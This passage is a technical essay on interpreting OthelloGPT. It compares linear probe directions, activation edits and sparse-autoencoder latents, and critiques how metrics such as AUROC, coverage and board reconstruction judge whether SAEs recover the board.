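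The list can also be incomplete. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether the latest move had flipped a given disc, and the F1 rose from 0.75 at the first point they measured to 0.97 at the sixth. Subtracting this "flipped" direction from the activations also affects which moves the network predicts. They call the variable unexpected. A program could use flips to update the board after every move, but an eight-layer network can't step through up to 60 moves that way, so they treat the variable only as a hint about how the network works out the board.

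Whether a disc has just flipped depends on two successive boards, so none of the 192 board properties captures it. If neither player forfeits, a disc that keeps its colour switches between "mine" and "theirs" when the turn passes. A disc that flips stays "theirs", because its owner and the player to move have both changed.

An SAE could have a latent that perfectly detects "C4 has just flipped" and still score poorly on it. Suppose C4 is theirs in 40 of 100 positions and has just flipped in 6 of them. The latent has a precision of 1 when scored against "C4 is theirs", but its recall is 0.15, so its F1 is 0.26. Other real variables could also be missing from the list, such as whether an opponent can still flip a disc.

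## What a probe direction shows about the model

The argument for blaming the SAE assumes that the direction a linear probe finds for a variable is the model's own direction for it. "The model's own direction" could mean the vector that earlier layers add to an activation to record that C4 is mine, or the vector that later layers use to read that fact. Training rewards a probe only for getting the labels right, so researchers have to test whether its direction matches either of these.

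### Only differences between weight vectors count

A probe's probabilities depend only on the differences between a square's three weight vectors, so the angles between the raw vectors can be misleading. For example, if activations had two dimensions, the weights for one square might be (1, 0) for mine, (−1, 0) for theirs and (0, 1) for empty. Adding (0, 5) to all three gives (1, 5), (−1, 5) and (0, 6), which produce the same probabilities. But the vectors for mine and theirs, which pointed in opposite directions with a cosine of −1, now point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92.

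This can happen in practice because, in plain gradient descent, the updates to the three vectors cancel out and their sum stays at its random initial value. Weight decay, which Nanda and colleagues used, shrinks this sum but may not remove it. The angle between an SAE latent and a single raw weight vector therefore means little.

Huben and colleagues avoided the problem with what they called "rectified" directions. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are a square's weight vectors for mine, theirs and empty, the rectified direction for mine is

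$$a - 0.5\,(b + c).$$

Adding the same vector to all three leaves this unchanged. Another remedy is to subtract the average of the three vectors from each, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* does before comparing probes. The two remedies agree, because

$$a - \tfrac{1}{3}(a+b+c) = \tfrac{2}{3}\big(a - 0.5\,(b+c)\big),$$

which is the rectified direction at two thirds of the length.

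A rectified direction is still a different classifier from the probe it came from. If the logits are 4 for mine, 1 for theirs and 0 for empty, the rectified score for mine is 3.5. If they are 4, 5 and −8, the score rises to 5.5, even though the probe labels the square theirs. Reducing three logits to one score loses information, so an AUROC calculated from that score can be lower than the probe's accuracy would suggest.

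Each square has only two independent differences, so the 192 weight vectors contain at most 128 directions that affect the probabilities. The four centre squares are never empty, which leaves 124 that matter in real games.

### Reading a variable and writing it

Suppose a network records two variables, $m$ and $n$, each either +1 or −1, by adding $m$ times the vector $u$ to $n$ times the vector $v$:

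$$x = m\,u + n\,v, \qquad u = (1, 0), \quad v = (0.6, 0.8).$$

These are the write directions. The dot product of $x$ with $u$ is $m + 0.6n$, which depends on both variables. Reading $m$ without $n$ requires a direction at right angles to $v$, which here is (0.8, −0.6). Its dot product with $x$ is $0.8m$, whatever $n$ is.

The cosine between the write direction (1, 0) and the read direction (0.8, −0.6) is 0.8, so a perfect SAE decoder direction for $m$ would have a cosine of only 0.8 with a perfect probe. With two variables, the cosine between a variable's best read direction and its write direction is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, where $c$ is the cosine between the two write directions. If $c$ were 0.95, the cosine between a perfect probe and a perfect decoder direction would be only 0.31.

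The distinction also applies inside an SAE, because the encoder reads and the decoder writes. Huben and colleagues' first SAE tied the two, so each latent had to use one vector for both. In the example, no single vector does both perfectly, because a latent that writes along $u$ also reads part of $n$. Its bias can stop it from firing at the wrong times, but its activation value still depends on $n$.

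*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a way to estimate write directions from the same data that a probe uses. The method predicts the activation from the labels, the reverse of what a probe does, and measures how far the activation moves, on average, when one variable changes. For a single yes-or-no variable, this is the average activation when the variable is true minus the average when it is false.

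If the regression has only one variable, this estimate also includes part of the directions of correlated variables. If $m$ and $n$ had a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the difference between averages would point along $u + 0.5v$, or (1.3, 0.4), which has a cosine of 0.96 with $u$. Discs on neighbouring squares often flip together, so a difference between averages for C4 probably includes some of D4's direction. Putting all the squares into one regression, as Brodjian and colleagues do with their variables, avoids this.

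The difference between reading and writing matters most when someone edits an activation. Suppose $m = n = 1$, so that $x$ is (1.6, 0.8), and we want to change $m$ to −1. Moving $x$ along the read direction until $m$ is −1 gives (0.32, 1.76), but also raises $n$ from 1 to 2.2. Subtracting $2u$ instead would change $m$ to −1 and leave $n$ at 1. An edit along a probe direction can therefore change the intended variable but also disturb others, which may go unnoticed if only the intended variable is measured afterwards.

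### Editing the board along probe directions

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, Nanda and colleagues took 1,000 partial games and chose a target board for each that differed by one flipped disc. At each layer, they added a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the activation, for example the vector for "mine" on a square that held an opponent's disc. They then compared the network's top $N$ predictions with the target board's $N$ legal moves, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors.

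Without an edit, the model's predictions had an average of 2.723 errors against the target board. This null baseline is above zero because flipping a disc changes which moves are legal. Adding a single vector at each layer to flip the disc reduced the average to 0.10. For edits that emptied an occupied square, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which changed activations by gradient descent through a nonlinear probe, did no better, with averages of 0.12 for flips and 0.11 for emptied squares.

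Two later papers report similar results. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, rebuilds the probes and reports "near perfect edit performance" with their directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* repeats the test on 1,000 held-out cases, this time counting a move as predicted when its probability is above 0.01. Errors are again close to zero, even when the paper edits several squares at once. But it tries edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 separately for each test case, and every combination of strengths when it edits several squares. The result therefore shows that some strength works in each position, but not that one strength works in all of them.

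Because these edits add a whole weight vector rather than the difference between two, they include whatever component the three vectors for a square share. This component has no effect on the probe but could affect the network. The low error counts suggest that it did little harm and that any disturbance to other squares was usually too small to change which moves were legal, though a count of legal moves would not detect subtler damage.

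Edits also work late in the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often had its legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the probe first decoded the whole board correctly. The network may have shortcuts for fuller boards, where most empty squares are legal. Even so, edits after move 30 cut the errors from 1.988 to 0.112, so the decoded board still influences the moves, although the network may not always depend on it.

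Results in chess are more mixed. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on chess games and then a linear probe for the piece on each square. They subtracted the probe vector for the piece the network was about to move, to test whether the network would act as if the piece were gone. They measured the share of the network's probability that fell on moves that would be legal without the piece. The edit raised this share from 41.0% to 88.8%, closing about four fifths of the gap to the 99.7% that the unedited network put on legal moves for the real board.

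The direction of the edit matters, not just its size. Adding a random vector of the same length left the network's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the probe edit left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time. The strength still needed tuning, because weak edits did little and very strong ones produced nonsense. In earlier work on chess, Davis and Sukthankar (2025) found in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)* that the strength should shrink exponentially as the input gets longer. A probe direction doesn't show how far the network itself would have moved along it.

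Davis and colleagues also tried to build edits from SAEs, but these left about 41% of the probability on legal moves, barely more than with no edit. In one version, they trained a probe on the SAE's latents and passed its weights through the decoder. This treats the weights for reading the latents as amounts to write, and the two-variable example shows why that can fail. The other version used the difference between average latent values with and without the piece, which estimates what to write. It also failed, so confusing the two kinds of direction can't be the whole explanation. Davis and colleagues attribute the failures to the SAE's training, which optimizes for reconstruction and not for units that make sense in chess.

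### Accurate probes that cannot steer

Brodjian and colleagues tested whether an accurate probe generally finds a direction that controls the network, as the Othello edits might suggest. They trained networks of OthelloGPT's size on standard Othello and three simpler variants. In the first variant, players can place a disc next to any of their own, and flanked discs flip as usual. The second has the same placement rule but no flips. The third keeps the standard placement rule, also without flips.

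They measured how well linear probes read the board with a skill score, where 1 means no errors and 0 means no better than always guessing each square's most common label. To edit the board, they made the smallest change to the activation that moves all of the probe's readings towards the target. Because this edit takes every square's reading into account, it avoids the side effect in the two-variable example, at least for variables the probe covers. For comparison, they also tried replacing the activation with the output of an inverse map, a small network trained to predict the whole activation from a board.

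Their edit index compares the edited prediction with the correct predictions for the new board and for the old one, using only the squares whose legality has changed:

$$\text{edit index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}} .$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the distances from the model's prediction to the correct predictions for the old and new boards. The index is −1 if the edit did nothing and +1 if it worked perfectly. An index of 0.82 in a single case would mean that the model's prediction was about ten times closer to the correct prediction for the new board than to that for the old one. The table gives averages over 1,000 edits that each flip one disc.

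| Rules | Skill from the move list | Skill from activations | Edit index, probe | Edit index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

The probes are most accurate in the two games where edits fail. In the last game, any given square always ends up the same colour, so a probe can predict the colour from whether the square is occupied. Even on a network with random weights, the probe has a skill of 1. The trained network doesn't have to represent colour separately, so the edit has nothing to change. The edit indices for the probe in the two adjacent-placement games, and for the inverse map in the one without flips, vary a good deal between training runs.

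The game with adjacent placement and no flips is a bigger problem for the premise, because colour does affect which moves are legal. When Brodjian and colleagues trained the inverse map only on activations from move 20, the move they were editing, its index rose to +0.86. An activation for the flipped board therefore exists, and the rest of the network responds to it correctly. Probes trained only on move 20 still reached just +0.26. The network has and uses a variable that a probe reads almost perfectly, yet the probe doesn't find a direction that controls it.

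Brodjian and colleagues tried replacing read directions with estimated write directions in a network that predicts views of two moving discs, where edits with probes also failed. The replacement made no real difference. The best result was −0.02, compared with +0.59 for the inverse map. They didn't report the same test for the Othello variants.

In standard Othello, edits worked about equally well on boards that a legal game could reach and on boards that none could (+0.79 and +0.84). Edits that flipped two discs at once also worked. If the network stored only whole familiar positions, impossible boards would probably be harder to create than real ones. These results support treating the squares as separately editable, which was one of the points Bloom doubted.

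However, edits made at only one depth in Brodjian and colleagues' network worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. Probe accuracy doesn't show this, because it stays close to its peak in the later layers. By then, the network has probably worked out most of its predicted moves from the board, so the board is still readable but has little further effect.

Nanda and colleagues found that they had to edit several layers before the predictions changed. They suggest that information from earlier layers might remain after an edit, or that later layers might undo the edit. Brodjian and colleagues needed to edit only one layer, perhaps because they chose the best edit strength at each depth, or because they used a different copy of the network.

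The choice of layer therefore matters when judging SAEs. Huben and colleagues trained their first SAE on activations after layer 6, which is at or just past the depth where single edits stopped working in Brodjian and colleagues' network. That depth may differ between copies of OthelloGPT. But if an SAE has no latent for C4, that is weaker evidence against it at a layer where the network may no longer use C4 than at one where editing C4 still changes the predicted moves.

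### Removing the directions and probing again

An edit can show that one direction works without showing that it is the only one. The network might keep a second copy of the board along other directions, and an SAE could find that copy and match the probe poorly. The removal test in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* is evidence against a second copy that a linear probe could read from the same activation. For each square, the paper takes two of the differences between the probe's weight vectors after the sixth layer and sets to zero the part of every activation that lies in the plane they span. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which the paper describes as "confirming uniqueness" of the board representation.

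If the result is right, it also constrains the write directions. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy can beat a constant guess exactly when the average activation differs between labels. If no such probe can beat a constant guess after the removal, the averages must have become equal, so all the differences between them must have been inside the removed plane. That wouldn't happen in the two-variable example. If $m$ and $n$ are independent, the averages for $m = 1$ and $m = -1$ differ by $2u$, and removing the read direction (0.8, −0.6) leaves 60% of that difference. A clean result for OthelloGPT would mean that a probe's plane for a square nearly contains the directions along which the average activation changes with that square's label.

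The 33% is unlikely to be ordinary accuracy, however, because a probe with no information should learn to guess the most common label. For the centre squares, which are never empty, that guess is right at least half the time. Nanda and colleagues report similar figures, 34% to 37%, for probes on a network with random weights. But when Brodjian and colleagues trained such a probe, it made fewer than half as many errors as guessing the most common label. The figures near a third might come from averaging accuracy over the three labels, or from probes that didn't train properly. Until someone repeats the removal test and reports how the probe compares with guessing the most common label, the 33% result is good evidence that most of the readable information is gone, but not that all of it is.

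The test also covers only one depth and one position in the move list. Activations at earlier moves could still hold information that later attention layers can read. A nonlinear copy of the information could also survive, because equal averages don't mean the activations are the same. The paper doesn't report what happens to the predicted moves after the removal, which would show whether the network depended on the plane.

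Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the network stores each square as a separate unit. Suppose the network has no vector for "C4 is mine". Instead, it adds $p$ when C4 and D4 are both mine, adds $q$ when C4 is mine and D4 is theirs, and adds nothing when C4 is theirs. Let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors. A probe can read C4 perfectly along $p + q$, since the dot product is 1 when C4 is mine and 0 otherwise. Removing that direction turns $p$ into $(p-q)/2$ and $q$ into $(q-p)/2$. If the two cases are equally common, they now average to zero, the same as when C4 is theirs. A new linear probe then learns nothing about C4, so the removal test would confirm a unique direction for C4 even though the network represents only combinations of squares.

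An SAE trained on this network could reasonably learn one latent for $p$ and one for $q$, but no latent for C4. A probe direction can be real, unique and useful for edits even if it isn't one of the components the network uses to build its activations.

### Separate directions or shared parts

The opposite possibility is that the pieces are more general than single squares, with one part for the square and another for its label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* builds this structure into the probe by giving each square $s$ a vector $r_s$ and each label $c$ a vector $f_c$. A learned linear map $M$ turns the activation $x$ into a matrix, and the probe's logit for a square and label is

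$$B = M(x), \qquad \ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B\, f_c .$$

In the version the paper studies most closely, each square vector has 52 numbers and each label vector has 2, so $B$ is a 52 × 2 matrix. The name comes from the tensor product, which here means multiplying every entry of $r_s$ by every entry of $f_c$ to represent a particular label on a particular square.

This is still a linear probe, because each logit is a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the activation. Multiplying out the formula gives the weight vector for any square and label:

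$$w_{s,c} = f_{c,1}\,A_1 r_s + f_{c,2}\,A_2 r_s .$$

All the squares share $A_1$ and $A_2$, the two 512 × 52 halves of $M$. The weight vectors for "C4 is mine" and "D4 is mine" differ only in the 52 numbers in $r_s$, and those for "C4 is mine" and "C4 is theirs" differ only in the two numbers in $f_c$. The weight vectors recovered this way are very similar to those of the paper's separately trained ordinary probes, once the part common to each square's three labels is removed.

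Almost four fifths of the reduction in weights, from 98,304 to 56,582, comes from softmax, which makes one of the three vectors for each square redundant. Two vectors per square are enough, and they take 64 × 2 × 512 = 65,536 weights. Structure shared among the squares brings the number down from 65,536 to 56,582, or by about 14%.

The paper tests whether ordinary probes compressed by truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) do as well as the tensor product probe. Truncated SVD approximates a matrix by keeping only its $k$ strongest components. With $k = 80$, the compressed probes have about as many weights as the tensor product probe but are only 85% accurate. They need $k = 120$, and about 50% more weights than the tensor product probe, to match its 99% accuracy. The paper concludes that the tensor product probe has found structure beyond low rank.

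That comparison slightly favors the tensor product probe, which is trained to predict the labels within its size limit. The SVD compresses probes after training and keeps whatever best preserves their weights, whether or not it helps predict the labels. An ordinary low-rank probe trained from the start on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

A more revealing comparison in the paper replaces OthelloGPT's activations with made-up ones. Each of the 192 combinations of square and label gets an independent random vector, and the activation for a real Othello board is the sum of the 64 vectors that apply. Combinations with the same square or the same label therefore have no component in common. A tensor product probe trained on these activations is also 99% accurate, so high accuracy can't show that a network builds its board from square vectors and label vectors.

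The evidence for shared structure has to come from the square vectors themselves. The paper measures how similar each pair of vectors is, and how much of the variation in similarity can be predicted from the number of rows and columns between the two squares. This share is 54% for OthelloGPT and 24% for the random coding. The 24% must come from the probe's design and the patterns in real boards, since the random coding has no other source of structure. For a third probe, trained on boards with every square's colour chosen at random, the share is 3%. About 60% of the nearest neighbours among OthelloGPT's square vectors are also neighbours on the board, much more than in either comparison.

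OthelloGPT's activations seem to relate nearby squares to each other in a way that board statistics alone don't explain. Without the random coding, it would have been easy to credit the network with all 54%. The percentage also depends on which of many equivalent solutions training settles on. Stretching or skewing all the square vectors together, and adjusting $M$ to compensate, changes the similarities but not the predictions. All three probes have this freedom, so comparing them is more informative than any one score.

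Edits with the tensor product probe also leave almost no errors. This is limited additional evidence, because the probe's directions are so close to those of ordinary probes that the edits would be expected to work anyway. The paper claims only that the 192 directions can be factored into the components that the probe recovers, such as separate subspaces for squares and colours. It explicitly does not claim that OthelloGPT performs tensor products or uses these components itself.

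Davis and colleagues found that, in their chess network, the weights of a probe for a piece's type and colour together are roughly the sum of the weights of two separate probes, one for type and one for colour. So the direction for a black pawn on a square is approximately a "black" direction plus a "pawn" direction. An SAE could represent that pawn with one latent or with two, and the probe for black pawns would be equally accurate either way.

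## What counts as a match between a latent and a board property

Huben and colleagues found latents for 9 of 180 board properties. Later in 2024, Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt almost the whole board from the latents of SAEs trained at a similar depth. Some of this difference comes from using different networks and SAEs, but the two teams also counted different things as a match. Blaming the SAE for a low count assumes that the score detects any latent that carries a board property, and the common scores often miss such latents.

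### Nine of 180

Huben trained his own copy of OthelloGPT on 640,000 games, about 3% as many as Li and colleagues used. It got legal moves wrong about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original, which he attributed to the shorter training. His linear probes mislabelled 10% of squares, while Hazineh and colleagues' best probes mislabelled 0.5%. Either his network represented the board less accurately than the original, or his probes decoded it less accurately.

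To judge probes and latents by the same standard, he counted a direction as an accurate classifier if its AUROC was above 0.9, a threshold he called "semi-arbitrary". By this standard, the rectified probe directions accurately classified 180 of the 192 board properties. The other 12 concern the four centre squares. Four of those 12 are the properties of a centre square being empty, which have no positive cases and therefore no AUROC.

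Huben trained an SAE with 1,024 latents and a tied encoder and decoder on activations after layer 6. About 122 latents were active at a time, and the reconstruction explained 83% of the variance in the activations. Nine latents passed the threshold, all for whether a square was empty. The best latent for who owned a disc scored 0.86, on a corner square, and the best away from the corners scored 0.828. Empty squares and corners are the easy cases because neither involves flips.

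Huben then trained the SAE ten times with different random seeds. The successful latents kept appearing on the ring of squares around the centre and in the corners, and latents passed the threshold for "mine" or "theirs" only in the corners. An unlucky seed therefore can't explain the low count.

The training method matters more. After commenters suggested separate encoder and decoder weights and earlier layers, Huben raised the count to 33 of 180. In one run on layer 3, an SAE found up to 30 accurate classifiers, but only one was for the 20 squares one step in from the edge. Someone who later reused his code at layer 3 got 29 with the usual sparsity penalty, 45 with the best of several alternatives, and one with no pressure towards sparsity. Even the 45, which came from a search for settings with a high count, is only a quarter of 180.

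The use of a rough copy of the network could also explain the results, but a comment by Andy Arditi makes this less likely. His team had trained SAEs with various widths and sparsity penalties at layer 6 of Li and colleagues' original network, and he reported "extremely similar results". The team hadn't written up the work, so there are no figures to compare with the 9 or the 33.

Bloom asked how well the network predicted moves when the SAE's reconstruction replaced its activations, and Huben replied that he hadn't tested this. The test would have helped to explain the missing matches. If the predictions had become much worse, the SAE had probably lost much of the board information, perhaps in the 17% of variance it failed to explain. If they had stayed accurate, the reconstruction must have kept the board information the network used, spread over latents in a way the count didn't detect.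 Another commenter thought that the SAEs were substantially undertrained and suggested 10 or 100 times more data.

### What an AUROC threshold lets through

Suppose a latent is simply on or off. It fires on a share $r$ of the positions where a property is true and on a share $f$ of those where it is false. With ties counting as half,

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + r - f).$$

Passing 0.9 therefore requires $r - f$ to be above 0.8, so even a latent that never fires wrongly must fire in more than 80% of the true cases. Suppose a latent fires exactly when C4 and D4 are both mine, and D4 is mine in half the positions where C4 is. For "C4 is mine", $r$ is 0.5 and $f$ is 0, so the AUROC is only 0.75, even though C4 is mine every time the latent fires.

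Another latent might fire whenever C4 is occupied, regardless of the disc's colour. Discs cover about 53% of the board on average over a game, so a typical square is mine in about 27% of positions, theirs in 27% and empty in the rest. Scored on "C4 is mine", this latent has an $r$ of 1 and an $f$ of 27/73, or 0.37. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.82, which is higher than that of the latent that is never wrong.

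Huben's best scores for disc ownership, 0.828 and 0.86, are about what a latent would get if it detected only whether a square was occupied. For example, a latent for an occupied corner would score 0.86 if a disc stood there in 44% of positions. His latents may have encoded something about colour, but these scores aren't evidence that they did. A latent for "occupied" even scores above 0.9 for both "mine" and "theirs" if the square is occupied in fewer than a third of positions. Comparing only positions where the square holds a disc would remove the problem, because a latent that didn't depend on colour would then score 0.5.

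*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* uses a less strict standard. It trains SAEs with ten random seeds, keeps the top 50 latents in each with an AUROC above 0.7, and counts how often each square appears among them. An AUROC above 0.7 only requires $r - f$ to exceed 0.4, so both latents in the example would count as matches for "C4 is mine". If an SAE split every property evenly between two such latents, every property would have a match by this standard, though none would by Huben's.

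The paper's maps for SAE latents and linear probes measure different things. The SAE maps show how well latents classify squares, while the probe maps count the MLP neurons whose weights have a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the "mine" probe. The paper finds more structure in the SAE maps, but this doesn't support its conclusion that SAEs give the more robust view of the board.

### Angles between latents and probes

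Huben also found the SAE latent with the highest cosine similarity to each of the 192 rectified probe directions. He described the two sets of directions as relatively close and argued that a cosine of 0.6 was enough for an almost perfect classifier.

A cosine of 0.6 is far higher than chance would usually produce. Cao and colleagues put the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in this space at about 0.035, and the largest of 1,024 random cosines would be around 0.14. Real activations don't fill the space evenly, so the true chance level is probably higher. A cosine of 0.6 suggests that the SAE found directions related to the board, but it doesn't measure how well the SAE's latents classify squares.

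A latent with a fixed cosine to a probe direction can have different AUROCs, depending on the activations. Let $d$ be a perfect probe direction for a variable $m$, and let $e$ be a perpendicular direction that carries another variable, $n$. Both variables are +1 or −1. A latent that reads along $0.6d + 0.8e$ has a cosine of 0.6 with the probe. If the activation is $m\,d + 0.1\,n\,e$, the latent's score is $0.6m + 0.08n$, which always has the same sign as $m$, so its AUROC for $m$ is 1. If the activation is $m\,d + n\,e$, the score is $0.6m + 0.8n$, which always has the same sign as $n$, and the AUROC for $m$ falls to 0.75 if the four combinations of $m$ and $n$ are equally common.

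Huben found latents with a high cosine and a poor AUROC. One of them fired when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when E2 to E6 were. Such a latent would point partly towards the probe direction for each of those squares, but it would miss most of the positions in which a given square, such as F4, was white.

A low cosine can also mislead, because a variable's read and write directions can differ. Scores based on when a latent fires avoid both problems.

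### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues used two scores of this kind, coverage and board reconstruction. For both, they turn each latent into a yes-or-no classifier. Latent $i$ counts as on when its activation value exceeds a fraction $t$ of the highest value it reaches in the data:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad f_i(x) > t\, f_i^{\max}.$$

They try ten values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9. Karvonen describes a latent in the chess network that shows why the choice of $t$ matters. When the latent is active at all, a white knight is on f3 98% of the time and a black bishop is on g4 79% of the time. When the latent is above half its maximum, the bishop is on g4 98% of the time.

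Coverage asks whether each property has a latent of its own. It takes the highest F1 that any latent reaches on each property $g$ in the list $\mathcal{G}$, and averages these values:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\, \max_{i}\, F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

The definition as written allows a different threshold for each property. The surrounding text seems to describe a single threshold for the whole SAE, and so does Cao and colleagues' account of the released evaluation code. A single threshold can't produce a higher score than separate thresholds.

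Board reconstruction uses all the latents together. On 1,000 games, it finds every pair of latent and property for which the latent's precision is at least 0.95, and labels the latent with that property. A latent can have several labels. On 1,000 other games, it then predicts that a property is true whenever at least one latent with that label is on:

$$P_g(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{for some latent } i \text{ labelled } g.$$

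The score is the F1 of the predicted board, averaged over positions. In the published formula, the best threshold is chosen separately for each position, which would require knowing the true board. Karvonen's own account describes scoring the boards at each threshold and reporting the highest score, which avoids that requirement. Cao and colleagues describe pooling all squares and positions into one F1.

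The 0.95 threshold applies to each latent separately, so the rebuilt board can be less precise. Suppose ten latents are labelled "C4 is mine", and each is right on 95 of its 100 firings. If their correct firings together cover 200 positions, but their mistakes all fall on different positions, the combined prediction is right 200 times and wrong 50 times, which gives a precision of 0.8. A high reconstruction score therefore requires the latents' mistakes to be rare or to overlap.

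The table gives the best Othello scores that Karvonen and colleagues report. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the Othello network, so the highest coverage and the highest reconstruction may come from different SAEs.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 |

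The SAE scores about half as high as the probe on coverage and almost as high on reconstruction. Chess shows the same pattern, but the exact gap between the two measures is uncertain because the paper gives the best coverage and reconstruction scores for pieces on squares as 0.48 and 0.85 in one table and 0.41 and 0.67 in another.

### Dividing a property between latents

The difference between the two Othello scores is what we should expect if several latents share each property. Call the property A, and suppose that another property, B, is true in half the positions where A is true. The SAE has one latent for "A and B" and another for "A and not B". Each is right whenever it fires, but catches only half the cases of A, so its F1 is

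$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67 .$$

Suppose two latents divide A evenly, so that exactly one fires whenever A is true and neither fires otherwise. Coverage counts only the best single latent, so it is 0.67, but board reconstruction uses both and recovers A perfectly. If $k$ latents divide A in the same way, coverage is $2/(k+1)$, which is 0.5 for three latents and 0.4 for four, while reconstruction stays at 1.

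Karvonen and colleagues explain their results by noting that many latents detect a configuration of pieces with high precision, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Bloom suggested that the sparsity penalty may encourage such combinations, but these latents lower coverage whatever their cause.

Reconstruction can also be lower than coverage. If an SAE had one latent for each property, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 1 at every threshold, its coverage would be 0.97, but its reconstruction score would be 0 because no latent would be precise enough to be labeled. Reconstruction is also lower for some strategic properties in chess. The best coverage is 0.54 and the best reconstruction is 0.27 for whether the player to move can give check, compared with 0.38 and 0.13 for whether there is a fork. Karvonen and colleagues say that few latents predict an available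 check with a precision above 0.95.

The values below, calculated for four imaginary SAEs, show how the scores differ. The properties are "this square is mine" and "this square is theirs", for a typical square that is mine in 27% of positions and theirs in another 27%. AUROC is for the best single latent.

| Latents for each square | AUROC | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for mine, one for theirs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
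| Two for mine and two for theirs, divided evenly | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 |
| One for "occupied" | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0 |
| None, but one latent in the SAE is always active | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0 |

Coverage can't distinguish the second SAE, which has complete information about the colour of every disc, from the third, which has none. Karvonen and colleagues' best SAE has a reconstruction score of 0.95, which rules out anything like the third SAE. The score shows that the latents carry nearly all the information about who owns each disc, and that a simple rule can extract it.

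### How high a useless latent scores

Coverage has no natural zero. If a property is true in a share $p$ of positions, a latent that is always active catches every true case with a precision of $p$, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2p}{1+p} .$$

A latent that is always active has an F1 score of 0.18 for a property that is true 10% of the time and 0.67 for one that is true half the time. Coverage uses the highest-scoring latent for each property, so any SAE with such a latent scores at least this well on each property.

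In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, coverage for "the player to move can give check" was 0.54 on the trained network and 0.52 on a network with random weights. An always-active latent would also reach 0.52 if the property were true in 35% of positions. Without the random network for comparison, 0.54 might look like a partial success.

On that same random network, a linear probe for the property scored 0.19, compared with the SAE's 0.52. When the evidence for a fairly rare property is weak, a probe will usually predict that the property is absent, which helps accuracy but lowers F1. Coverage instead uses the latent and threshold with the highest F1. The SAE's higher score therefore doesn't mean that it extracted more information than the probe, since scores in such tables can differ because of how each method sets its threshold as well as what information it can extract.

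Board reconstruction has a much lower floor, because a useless latent rarely has a precision of 0.95, but the floor isn't zero. Unless a player forfeits a turn, the disc just placed belongs to the next player's opponent, so an SAE that detects only the latest move token can identify the owner of one disc. With $n$ discs on the board, this gives an F1 of $2/(n+1)$, which averages about 0.08 over a game, the same as the random network's score. The agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a score of 0.08 requires no information about the board beyond the last move.

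### 128 properties or 192

The floor of coverage raises a doubt about the published figures for Othello, because the best SAE on a random network has a published coverage of only 0.27, while a latent that is always active would score about 0.4. A typical disc property is true in about 27% of positions, which gives an always-active latent an F1 of about 0.42. The average over all squares would be slightly lower, because squares differ and the formula flattens as $p$ grows, but it should still be around 0.4. An SAE doesn't have to contain an always-active latent. But a latent that fires from move 30 onwards would do even better, with an F1 of about 0.5 on a typical square outside the centre, and one might expect an SAE to be able to tell early positions from late ones even on a network with random weights.

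Cao and colleagues report in an appendix that the released evaluation code has 192 properties for Othello, including 64 for whether each square is empty. The code masks those 64, so only 128 can score above zero, but it still divides the total by 192. The highest possible coverage is therefore 128/192, or 0.667. They say this is why the coverage scores in their comparison of SAEs peak near 0.5, and they leave the scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with those of Karvonen and colleagues.

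If the published figures have the same problem, multiplying them by 1.5 corrects it. The trained network's coverage would rise from 0.52 to 0.78, and the random network's from 0.27 to about 0.41, close to the expected floor. Board reconstruction wouldn't change, because its formula doesn't divide by the number of properties.

The paper gives two reasons to doubt the correction. It defines 128 properties for Othello and divides by the number of properties in the list. It also reports a coverage of 0.99 for the linear probe, which would be impossible if the maximum were 0.667. The published SAE scores can contain the error only if the probe's score was calculated separately.

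Cao and colleagues' results still support correcting 0.52 to 0.78. They scored several SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had released. If the published 0.52 were a true average over 128 properties, the same SAE would score only about 0.35 under code that divides by 192, but Cao and colleagues' best scores are near 0.5. The comparison isn't exact, since they also included their own SAEs and used positions before both players' moves, but those differences would have to be large to explain the gap. Together with the random network's suspiciously low score, this makes 0.78 the more likely value. Karvonen and colleagues' code is public, so reading the part that produced the table would settle the question.

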